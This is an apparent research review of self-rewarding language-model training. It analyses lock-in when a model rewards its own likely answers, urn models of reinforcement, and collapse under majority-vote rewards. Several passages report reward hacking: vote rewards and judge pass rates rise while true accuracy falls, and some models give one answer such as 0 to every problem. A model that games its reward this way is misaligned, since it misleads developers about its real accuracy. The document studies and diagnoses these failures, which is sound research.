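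The proof covers log-linear policies, in which fixed features determine the log-odds and training changes only their weights. It confines the weights to within a fixed distance of their starting values and assumes that moving them in any direction measurably changes the policy's answers. Wu and colleagues could derive a bound on the objective's smoothness, but it was too large to give a useful rate, so they assumed a smaller one.

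The theorem also assumes that the sampled gradients are correct on average. But the algorithm as printed differentiates the loss on answers already drawn from the policy, so it omits the policy's effect on which answers appear, which the objective includes. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the printed algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues criticise a similar omission in ordinary training.

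To match the theory, Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer of three models. For LLaMA-3 8B, the best setting of the penalty raised the win rate against reference answers from 5% to 13%. For Phi-3, the win rate rose from 16% to 23%, but the loss rate also rose, from 40% to 43%, because there were fewer ties. These results measure final quality, so they fit the claim that the penalty improves optimisation but do not test the convergence rate.

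Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, justify their training loop by analogy with expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that alternates between two steps, neither of which can lower the likelihood being maximised. They train the policy on the judge's scores, then retrain the judge on labels that rank the new policy's answers above the old policy's. The analogy is weak because those labels assume that the policy improved. If it got worse, the judge learns to prefer worse answers.

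In practice the method relies on safeguards. Shi and colleagues keep a new policy only if it beats the previous one on at least 60% of validation prompts, discard labels that the current judge confidently contradicts, and restart the judge from its original weights at each update. The current judge also picks the winner on each validation prompt, so passing the 60% test shows improvement only by that judge's standard.

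### Experiments that vary the schedule

In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) varied how often training switches between policy and judge. One model writes both the answers and the rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a small frozen model uses to score those answers. Training updates the policy for K steps, then the rubric writer for K steps. The table gives the policy's average score on twelve benchmarks and the rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge ranks good answers above bad ones.

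| Steps per phase, K | Policy average (%) | Rubric accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.9 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 68.5 | 44.5 |
| 20 | 68.6 | 46.9 |
| 50 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

The policy does best at K = 50, but all five results are within 1.4 points of each other, and the schedule with the most accurate rubrics does not produce the best policy. K sets the length of both phases, so the judge gets one update per policy update at every value of K. The experiment therefore tests how often to switch between updating the judge and updating the policy, not how fast the judge should change relative to the policy.

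*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches from training the policy to updating the rubrics when the rewards no longer separate the policy's answers well. The average policy phase shortened from 27.0 steps in the first half of training to 21.4 in the second, while rubric phases stayed close to 12. The rubrics' share of all steps thus rose from about 31% to 36%, whereas the two-timescale theorem requires the judge's relative speed to fall towards zero. This adaptive schedule still beat the best fixed alternation on average, with fewer updates. A judge that changes too slowly can leave the policy without a useful reward, and convergence theorems do not account for this.

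Training can become unstable when updates are frequent. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports that earlier online algorithms improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. Its own algorithm updates the reward model and then the policy on every batch, and avoids the collapse by making a small change to the policy's update rule, without lowering the learning rate.

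## Lock-in when a model rewards its own likely answers

When the reward is the policy's own log-probability, the loop is simple enough to solve exactly. With r_t = log π_t and a rolling reference, the regularised update gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(β log π_t(y)) = π_t(y)^(1+β).

Each round raises every probability to the power 1 + β and rescales the results so that they sum to one. After T rounds,

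π_T(y) ∝ π_0(y)^((1+β)^T).

Under the ideal update, the loop provably locks in the model's initial ranking of answers. Each round multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by 1 + β, so no answer can ever overtake another.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a model starts with probability 0.40 on a wrong answer, 0.35 on the right one and 0.25 on a third answer.

| Round | Exponent | Wrong | Right | Other |
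|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 0.461 | 0.355 | 0.184 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 0.690 | 0.281 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 45.3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The right answer's probability rises slightly at first because both leading answers take probability from the third. It peaks in round 7 and then falls almost to zero. A developer who stopped training at the peak would record a small improvement, even though the loop was already moving toward the wrong answer.

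Letting the judge change along with the policy affects only how fast lock-in happens. If the judge stays frozen as log π_0 while the reference still updates each round, the exponent is 1 + βT, which grows linearly. The wrong answer's probability still passes 0.99, but in round 335 instead of round 38. The lock-in comes from using the starting model's preferences as the reward. A fixed reference can limit how far the exponent grows.

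### When sharpening raises accuracy

Training a model towards responses it already scores highly adds no information, but it can raise accuracy. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a computational explanation. Finding a model's most likely full response is NP-hard in the worst case, whereas computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. A model may therefore score a good response highly and still seldom produce it.

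They use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards responses to which it gives a high self-reward, and they focus on the reward log π_base(y|x), where π_base is the starting model. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a share ε of prompts, it gives the starting model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, is certain to find that response if its probability is above 1/2, but may miss it otherwise.

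A sample-based learner must draw the top response before favouring it. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty by the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π_base(y*(x)|x), where y*(x) is the top response. A response with probability 0.001 takes 1,000 samples on average to appear once. The researchers prove that for some classes of models, any sample-based method needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the coverage coefficient and to 1/ε². Fine-tuning on the most likely of N sampled responses comes close to this limit. Their reinforcement-learning version has the same ideal solution as one round of the recursion above. Its guarantee also requires the top response to be more likely than every other by some fixed factor.

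Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the most likely one. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but the results against greedy decoding were mixed. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the selected responses gave a 19% relative gain over greedy decoding on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 2% on the easier GSM8k. These figures are favourable because the team chose promising combinations of model and task and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

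Selecting likelier responses sometimes lowered accuracy. One reason was that the model was too weak for its likelihoods to be a useful guide. The other was that selecting by likelihood favours short responses, which leave out useful reasoning. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so longer responses tend to be less likely.

A reward on whole responses can overturn a correct majority. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over six wordings, and a wrong answer in two wordings with probabilities 0.25 and 0.15, so the most likely single response is wrong. With β = 0.1, the recursion reduces the right answer's share from 60% to about 1% in 20 rounds. A majority vote over final answers would have rewarded the right answer.

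He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its samples sharpen the model's starting distribution. Sharpening helps where initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly where it does not. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) states that the outcome on a single problem depends on whether the initial majority is correct.

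Accuracy on a set of prompts starts at the average probability of the right answer. If sharpening runs to completion, it ends at the share of prompts on which the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 and is the most likely one on 70% of prompts, but has probability 0.3 and trails another answer on the rest. Accuracy then rises from 37% to 70%, even though the model stops giving the right answer on the other 30% of prompts.

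### The theorems of Fu and colleagues

Huang and colleagues analyse one round of training. Fu and colleagues extend the analysis to many rounds, with reward log π_t and a rolling reference. Their main quantity is the policy condition number,

κ_t = E_x[1 / π_t(y_t*(x)|x)],

where y_t*(x) is the current policy's most likely response to prompt x. This is the coverage coefficient, recalculated for each new policy. It equals 1 for a policy that is certain on every prompt. In the three-answer example, it falls from 2.5 to 1.45 after 20 rounds and 1.002 after 40. For long texts it can be enormous. If no token on the most likely path has a probability above 0.9, a 100-token response gives a condition number of at least 37,600.

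Their first theorem concerns a single round. Let n be the number of samples and Π the set of models that training can produce. For some hard problem, any algorithm's failure rate satisfies

P_x[π_1(y_1*(x)|x) ≤ 1/2] ≳ √(κ_0 · log|Π| / n),

where ≳ ignores constants and logarithmic factors. According to this bound, one round is unreliable if κ_0 · log|Π| is about as large as n. In the hard problem, most prompts carry no information. Each of the others has many possible responses, one of them about twice as likely as any other, and a learner with few samples cannot tell which.

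The proof bounds how often the new model fails to favour the starting model's top response, but the theorem is about the new model's own top response, y_1*. An algorithm that ignored its samples and always gave one fixed response with certainty would never fail by the theorem's criterion, so the bound cannot hold for every algorithm. The statement the proof does support is close to the lower bound that Huang and colleagues had already established.

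The main result, Theorem 5.3, covers T rounds with n samples each. It assumes that Π contains the ideal updated policy and uses two constants. The minimum confidence c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to its own top response, over all prompts and rounds. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds. With high probability,

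P_x[π_T(y_T*(x)|x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Fu and colleagues interpret the bound as describing two stages. In the first, the model becomes more consistent with itself, and the influence of a poor start, represented by κ_0, shrinks exponentially. In the second, that influence is negligible and the error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. They conclude that repeated self-rewarding can succeed where a single round would fail.

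The proof bounds each round's failure rate in terms of the previous condition number, then converts this bound into the recurrence κ_t ≤ M + K√κ_{t−1}, with M = 1 + 1/c. Because the square root grows slowly, the right-hand side has a fixed point U, and applying it repeatedly brings any larger value down towards U geometrically.

### What the contraction adds

The definition of c already limits the condition number κ_t. If every policy in the run gives its top response a probability of at least c, κ_t is at most 1/c in every round, including round 0.

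- √κ_0 is at most 1/√c, so the bracket lies between 1/√c and 2/√c for every T. However many rounds the loop runs, iteration improves the bound by at most a factor of two.
- A corollary gives the number of rounds needed to suppress the starting model's influence as roughly log(cκ_0)/log(1 + √(nc)). Since cκ_0 is at most 1, this number is never positive, and the condition holds before training begins.
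- The fixed point U is greater than M and therefore greater than 1/c. The contraction brings κ down from values that the assumption has already ruled out.

The contraction therefore adds almost nothing to the assumption of minimum confidence. A theorem that explains recovery from a poor start would have to derive that minimum from the loop's own behaviour.

For the ideal update, the power-law recursion does this directly. The top answer's probability never falls, so the starting policy's minimum confidence holds throughout. The log-probability gap also grows by a factor of 1 + β each round. If a prompt has m possible answers and its initial gap is γ_0, the probability left for the other answers after T rounds is at most

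(m − 1) · exp(−γ_0 · (1+β)^T).

In the three-answer example, this gives 0.005 after 40 rounds, and the actual value is 0.002. Confidence grows very quickly, as Fu and colleagues claim, and approaches certainty.

The theorem also assumes much larger updates than the example does. It requires a KL coefficient of at most order 1/√n, so the update strength β must be at least order √n. With 10,000 samples, β is at least about 100, ignoring constants, and a single ideal round would raise the answer's probability from 0.40 to above 0.99999. The bound is informative only with very large samples. If c = 0.01 and γ = δ = 0.1, bringing the limiting bound down to 10% takes about 100 million samples per round, ignoring constants and logarithms.

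The theorem defines success only by confidence, so the wrong answer in the example counts as a success once its probability reaches 0.998. The single-round step of the proof is evidence of lock-in, because it shows that, on most prompts, the new policy gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the previous policy's most likely answer. If δ is below 1/2, that answer remains the most likely. A lower failure rate in each round therefore makes the loop keep the starting model's most likely answers more reliably, whether they are right or wrong.

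*A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* uses a different criterion. An outside verifier filters the model's outputs, and the paper's guarantees are about expected reward. In this setting, a better model produces more accepted data, which supports further improvement until the gains level off.

Fu and colleagues defend log-probability as a reward because earlier theoretical work uses it and because it isolates the loop's internal stability. They also cite experiments by Du and colleagues in which it outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. These are reasonable grounds for studying the reward, but the theorem still does not cover a model that grades answers under a separate prompt, as in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. Such a judge can score an unlikely answer above a likely one, and the power law then fails. Fu and colleagues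 also point out that self-rewarding models improve quickly and then plateau, as expected if the starting model's influence fades exponentially. But many other processes produce the same curve, including saturation of the judge's scores.

### Urns with random limits

The power-law recursion is deterministic, but actual training learns from random samples. Pólya's urn is the standard example of a random process in which each outcome makes the same outcome more likely in future. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats.

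The share of red balls converges with probability 1, but the limit is random and differs from run to run. Economists call this "lock-in", as Pemantle (2007) notes in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. Here every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the expected share never changes, so there is no drift toward either colour. The first ten draws account for 83% of the variance in the limit. By analogy, a model that learned from its own samples in ever smaller steps, with no judge, could settle on proportions determined mostly by its first few samples.

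A judge also favours whichever answer is ahead. Hill, Lane and Sudderth covered such cases by letting the probability of drawing red be any function f(x) of the current share x. The share follows the Robbins–Monro recursion with h(x) = f(x) − x and steps of about 1/n. If f is continuous, the share converges to the set of points where f(x) = x. Such a point is stable if h pushes the share back towards it from both sides, and Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved that the share has a positive probability of converging to a stable point. The economist W. Brian Arthur used such urns to explain how small early events can let one of several competing technologies take over a market.

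If h pushes the share away from the point on both sides, the point is unstable. Pemantle proved that the share then has probability zero of converging to it, provided that random movements in both directions persist nearby. From any step n, noise has some minimum chance of carrying the share a distance of order 1/√n from the point, and the outward push then has some minimum chance of preventing a return. Neither minimum depends on n, so the share almost surely does not settle there.

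One of Pemantle's urn examples resembles majority-vote training. Each step draws three balls with replacement and adds one of the majority colour, so a colour with share x is added with probability f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The share has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1, but 1/2 is unstable. Every run therefore converges to 0 or 1, even from an exact tie.

The power-law recursion also has an urn version, which draws each colour with probability proportional to its number of balls raised to the power 1 + β. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) recounts a result by Herman Rubin for urns that weight a colour with k balls by W(k). If the sum of 1/W(k) over all k is finite, the urn draws only one colour infinitely often. For W(k) = k^(1+β), the sum is finite for every positive β, so however weak the preference for the leader, every draw from some point on has the same colour.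 Either colour can win, though, whereas in the noise-free recursion the initial leader always wins.

If each draw also adds a few balls of the colour that was not drawn, the limit of the red share is no longer random. For example, each draw in Friedman's urn might add 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. The red share then converges to 1/2 in every run, but its expected distance from 1/2 after n draws shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/1001). Halving that distance takes more than 10^150 times as many draws, so the urn would look locked in during any run of practical length.

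In Hwang and Hwang's idealised loop, the policy's initial probabilities can determine whether it commits to an answer at all. With ten possible answers, this happens when the coefficient on the pull towards uniformity is between 0.1 and 0.278. If the other nine answers are equally likely, a coefficient above 0.178 stops a leading answer that starts with probability 0.2 from taking over, but one that starts at 0.4 requires a coefficient above 0.267. The same coefficient can therefore keep answers diverse on one prompt and let them collapse on another.

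### When two answers start nearly level

Sampling noise matters most when the starting model has no clear favourite. Let z_t be the log-odds of answer A against answer B. As an illustration, suppose that each round fits the policy to n of its own samples and then sharpens it:

z_{t+1} = (1 + β)(z_t + ε_t).

Near a tie, the sampling error ε_t has a standard deviation of about 2/√n. Dividing by the growth factor gives

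z_T / (1+β)^T = z_0 + ε_0 + ε_1/(1+β) + ε_2/(1+β)² + …,

and the sign of this sum determines the winner. An early error counts for more because later rounds have more time to amplify it. With β = 0.1, the first ten rounds contribute 85% of the variance. If A starts at 0.51 and B at 0.49, the approximate chances that B wins are:

| Samples per round | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
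| 10,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% |

How the noise enters matters as much as the number of samples. If the update starts from the exact current policy and only the reward contains sampling error, each round adds only β times as much noise before amplification. With 1,000 samples, this lowers B's chance from 40% to 0.2%.

Repeated runs could test another prediction of this model. Two runs from the same checkpoint should settle on the same answer wherever one answer was clearly the most likely at the start, even if that answer is wrong. They should disagree mainly on prompts where two answers were almost equally likely at the start.

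## Collapse in majority-vote training across many problems

Sharpening makes a policy converge to one answer on each prompt, and that answer can differ between prompts. However, majority-vote training on thousands of mathematics problems often ends with the policy giving the same answer to all of them. Whether this happens depends on the number of problems in the run, so an analysis of a single prompt cannot explain it.

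### A vote recomputed at every update

A majority vote counts the policy's latest answers, so its result can change at every update, and an answer that received a reward of 1 at one step may receive 0 at the next.

A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states that, for a single prompt, gradient training on this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Strictly, this requires the KL penalty to vanish or its reference policy to be updated during training. With a fixed reference, the probability stays below 1, as in the earlier two-answer vote, where it settled at 0.80. The difference is negligible at the weak penalties common in practice, such as a KL coefficient of 0.001 (β = 1,000).

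He and colleagues state a similar theorem, in which the probability of all answers except the majority answer shrinks geometrically, at a rate of e^(−β) per round in the notation used here. That rate applies to the ideal update. For ordinary gradient steps, they assume only that the majority answer's probability keeps rising, so it could still level off below 1. They also assume that the majority answer to each problem never changes. This assumption has failed on nearly every problem if a policy ends up answering 0 to everything.

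Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that a policy which gives an identical response to every prompt earns the maximum reward. So does any policy that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, even if its answers differ between prompts. With N problems and two possible answers to each, 2^N such policies earn full reward, and only two of them give the same answer to every problem. Because the reward is the same for all of them, the explanation for collapse to a single answer has to lie in how training changes the policy.

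### Accuracy rises, then collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. Average accuracy on three held-out competition sets at first rose about as fast as in a run rewarded with the true answers. It roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps. Then the majority-vote reward jumped, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, and accuracy collapsed. The final model wrote nearly random text followed by the same boxed answer for almost every problem.

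At this batch size, a full pass through DAPO takes 1,087 steps. If each pass visits every problem once, as is usual, accuracy began to fall when the policy had seen 37% to 55% of the problems, once each. Repeated training on individual problems cannot have caused this, so updates on some problems must have changed the answers to others. On the easier MATH set, which has 12,000 training problems, collapse came only after more than two passes.

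The changing vote contributed to the collapse. When the same researchers fixed the labels in advance using the starting model's votes, training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.

A run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, did not collapse even though the majority vote changed along with the policy. The policy settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that the samples soon agree on every problem when there are so few, so the gradient vanishes, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems they disagree on.

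### Stable with 128 problems, unstable with 512

To test the effect of dataset size directly, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The middle column of the table follows from those two numbers.

| Problems | Passes through the set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward hacking |
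| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

Reward hacking here means the majority-vote reward rose while the true accuracy of the rewarded answers fell. Across three random seeds, training on 32 problems never collapsed, while training on 512 problems always did. The smaller runs repeated each problem far more often, so a lack of training does not explain why they didn't collapse.

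He et al. suggest that training on a small set of problems leads to local overfitting, which leaves the policy's behaviour elsewhere largely intact. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation, but a twofold difference on the training prompts is weak evidence about how far the changes spread.

Wrong majority answers do not necessarily cause collapse. In another run, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32 problems, but accuracy on two held-out competitions had risen.

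Training on the full set collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings the team could find.

### Differences between models and rewards

Stability depends on the model as well as the number of problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 mathematics or science problems, with a majority vote over 16 answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose developers had added a trillion tokens of mathematical text to its pretraining, improved under the vote and remained stable on mathematics. The other models all failed when training continued.

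In one of the failures, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it still reasoned sensibly. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. All its samples gave the same answer, so the majority vote gave them full reward.

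Rahman and colleagues also tested self-certainty, which rewards a response for how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, and so is high when the model is nearly sure of each token. Training on it collapsed in every setting, after about 200 steps even for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. A plausible reason is that certainty scores almost always differ slightly and GRPO rescales those differences to full size, whereas a unanimous vote gives every answer the same reward, which makes the GRPO gradient zero.

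He and colleagues reported more favorable results for self-certainty. Of the five rewards they compared, self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through DAPO. The other three failed in more obvious ways. Rewarding a response's total probability led to very short answers, and both entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text. But He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward and used a single model. By comparison, Rahman and colleagues' best model, trained on 64 problems per step, had gone through its 1,024 problems about 12 times before it collapsed.

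A model's earlier training can change the outcome. Llama3.2-3B gained little from vote-based training unless Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned it on solutions that included the full reasoning. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not help.

### The push on a single problem

Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. It starts with one problem that has two possible answers, A and B. The policy gives A with probability p, and the majority vote uses three samples.

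Consider one of the three samples. It is A with probability p, and it then earns the reward unless both others are B, which happens with probability (1 − p)². Rewarding it pushes the log-odds of A up by 1 − p. The sample is B with probability 1 − p, and it then earns the reward unless both others are A. Rewarding it pushes the log-odds of A down by p. The average push is therefore

F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − p(1 − p)[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

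F is positive when A leads and negative when B leads, so training always favours the current leader. F is 0.048 at p = 0.6, rises to a maximum of about 0.096 at p = 0.79, and then falls to 0.043 at p = 0.95 because little probability is left to move.

Let z be the log-odds of A. F reaches its maximum, F* = 1/(6√3), at z* = ln(2 + √3), or about 1.317. F increases with z between −1.317 and 1.317, where p lies between 0.21 and 0.79. Ding shows that in this window of uncertainty, problems can reinforce a movement they all share.

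### A direction that all problems share

Ding writes the log-odds of problem i as

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v might be a preference for a particular number or a general bias towards short answers.

Suppose half the problems lean towards A with log-odds 0.5 and half towards B with log-odds −0.5. Their pushes on v cancel. If sampling noise then shifts every problem by 0.1 towards A, the first group, now at 0.6, pushes v towards A with strength 0.067, and the second, now at −0.4, pushes it towards B with strength 0.047. The average push is 0.010 towards A, so the shift grows.

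If the two groups had started at 2 and −2, the same shift would have produced pushes of 0.076 and −0.084, which average −0.004 and so reverse the shift. Confident problems therefore stabilise the shared direction, and uncertain ones destabilise it. Ding proves this for small shifts in the simplified model, to leading order when the number of problems is large.

### The race between local and shared movement

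Problems do not stay uncertain forever, because each one also sharpens by itself. Let N be the number of problems, η the learning rate and ⟨F⟩ the average push over all problems. Without the sampling noise,

dz_i/dt = (η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩.

The first term, local sharpening, has a factor of 1/N because u_i changes only when problem i is in the batch. The second term, the shared movement, has no such factor because every batch changes v. Adding problems therefore slows local sharpening but not the shared movement.

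Let a be the size of the log-odds, the same for all problems, and w a small shared shift. While the two groups remain balanced,

da/dt = (η/N) · F(a) and dw/dt = ηλ² · F′(a) · w.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N · F′(a)/F(a).

Integrating from the initial confidence a to the edge of the window gives the total amplification,

Λ = λ²N · ln[F*/F(a)],

and the shift grows by a factor of e^Λ before the problems leave the window. With a = 0.5, the logarithm is 0.514. If λ = 0.1, the factor is 1.7 for 100 problems and about 170 for 1,000.

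If noise starts the shift at size δ, the shift can overturn the problems that lean the other way once δ · e^Λ is of order 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)]).

The theory gives only a rough estimate of δ. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at an amplification of about 2.6, which can replace ln(1/δ) in the formula. For a = 0.5, N_c is then about 506 when λ = 0.1 and about 126 when λ = 0.2, so doubling the coupling cuts the safe number of problems to a quarter.

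The shared shift's initial growth rate does not depend on N. Well above N_c, the model therefore implies that collapse should take about the same number of steps regardless of dataset size. Collapse can come before the policy has seen every problem, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' run on DAPO.

### Simulations of the simplified model

Ding simulated the model with actual sampling, voting and mini-batches. The starting preferences were exactly balanced between the two answers, and the initial majority was right on 80% of problems. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the vote's reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer.

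The measured threshold was 536 problems at λ = 0.1 and about 100 at λ = 0.2. The second figure is lower than the calculated 126 because stronger coupling also lets more noise into the shared direction. Initial confidence had a large effect. At λ = 0.1, increasing a from 0.15 to 1.1 raised the threshold from 189 problems to 8,740.

Other settings mattered less. A 16-fold increase in batch size roughly doubled the threshold, and using 16 samples per vote instead of three roughly tripled it. Switching to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients, raised the threshold about ninefold.

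Close to the threshold, with 584 problems, runs with identical settings collapsed on some seeds but not on others. Sampling noise decided the outcome within about the first 100 of 300 passes. This is lock-in through early noise, but along a direction shared by all problems. When all problems started outside the window, no answer flipped, even in runs ten times as long.

Coupling between problems can also help prevent collapse. Ding added a second shared parameter, through which sharpening the policy on one problem made it more confident in its answer to every other problem. This raised the threshold, and once the effect was strong enough, no run with up to 32,768 problems collapsed.

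### A small Transformer, and where the predictions failed

Ding chose the coupling in the simplified model. To test a network that learns its own coupling, Ding trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Training used labels briefly, then only the majority vote. In one plain network, none of the six runs with 16 problems collapsed, while all six collapsed at every size from 512 problems up.

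A second version of the network took its output for each input and subtracted its output for the same input with the two halves swapped. This cancelled anything that raised the output equally for all inputs, which removed the shared direction. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding restored a strong shared direction through an adjustable output bias, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This intervention is the best evidence for the mechanism because it changes the supposed cause without changing the task or the rest of the network.

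Predicting which runs would collapse was much harder. Before vote-based training began, Ding measured the network's neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one problem changes the output on each other problem. Simulations based on these measurements matched the majority outcome in 71% of 154 combinations of network, settings and dataset size, slightly below the 73% that would have been matched by always predicting collapse.

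The simulations ranked the runs fairly well. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, they assigned the higher risk to the one that collapsed about 87% of the time. Most of this accuracy came from identifying the networks without a shared direction. The predicted risks were too low, averaging 46% when 71% of runs collapsed. For one confident plain network, the theory predicted essentially no amplification, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

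Part of the trouble is that the kernel changes during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 of the kernel's problem-specific part within a single pass. But the plain networks' kernels changed much less, so this cannot explain their unexpected collapses. Ding suggests that other shared directions or a chance imbalance in the starting answers caused those collapses, but did not separate the two explanations.

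Ding also tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. The theory implies that a bonus weight above 0.5 is always enough to stop the shared shift from growing. In the simplified model, the bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs without the bonus collapsed to giving one answer to everything. None of the 24 runs with weights of 0.5 or more did so, but their accuracy still fell to about chance.

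The network had other directions that affected many problems at once while keeping the answers balanced. In the initial kernel, the direction towards a single answer had a strength of 14,500, the next two had strengths of 5,100 and 2,500, and a typical problem's effect on itself was 94. When the strongest direction was suppressed, another became dominant, and the network grew confident in an arbitrary rule that had little to do with the task. A developer who monitored only the variety of answers would have missed this failure.

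### How far the theory reaches language models

Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Choosing λ between about 0.10 and 0.20, with a = 0.5, puts N_c between 128 and 512, the range in which He and colleagues' runs became unstable. But nobody has measured λ or the matching confidence for their model, and their runs used larger votes on problems with many possible answers. The agreement therefore shows only that the theory can be made to fit the result. The theory can also be made to fit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable with 1,024 problems, by assuming weaker coupling or greater confidence.

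The evidence for the role of initial confidence is better. Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of DAPO on which the starting model's votes were most nearly unanimous. Training on these roughly 5,800 problems showed no reward hacking over three passes, although the set was more than ten times as large as the one on which training collapsed in He and colleagues' experiment. The three passes took about 1,090 steps, well past the point when the run on all of DAPO began to fail. But the selected problems were also easier, so the experiment does not separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness.

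He and colleagues also found that models with less certain outputs collapsed sooner. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size already trained on reasoning, stayed above 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and its fine-tuned version lasted longer. The theory predicts this order, but the models differ in much more than confidence.

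Training a language model on one problem does affect its answers to others. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This resembles the protective coupling more than the harmful kind. A real model probably has both, and their balance may shift during training, as it did in the small Transformer.

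The shared direction may also be more complicated than a bias towards one answer. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned soundly and then gave 0 as its final answer, which looks like such a bias because only the last step went wrong. In Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, the reasoning had also broken down, so correcting the balance of final answers would address at most part of that failure.

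## Drift between the judge's scores and the truth

When majority-vote training collapsed in He and colleagues' experiments, the reward rose while the accuracy of the rewarded answers fell. A judge that reads an answer and decides whether it is right can fail in the same way. The size of the failure is easy to measure on questions with a known answer.

### The judge–truth gap

Suppose a judge either accepts or rejects each answer. Let EM be the policy's true accuracy, named after the exact match between a final answer and an answer key. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

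p = EM·(1 − FNR) + (1 − EM)·FPR,

and the judge–truth gap is

gap = p − EM = (1 − EM)·FPR − EM·FNR.

This identity holds for any judge that gives accept-or-reject verdicts. FPR is at most 1 and FNR is at least 0, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − EM. If a policy is right 90% of the time, even a judge that accepts everything overstates the policy's accuracy by only 10 percentage points.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a model with an accuracy of 0.209 and a judge with a false positive rate of 0.651 (the share of wrong answers it passed) and a false negative rate of 0.036 (the share of correct answers it rejected). The judge's overall pass rate is therefore 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. This is 0.507 higher than the model's accuracy, because wrong answers that passed add 0.515 and correct answers that were rejected subtract 0.008. At this accuracy, the gap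 can't exceed 0.791, which it would reach if the judge passed every answer.

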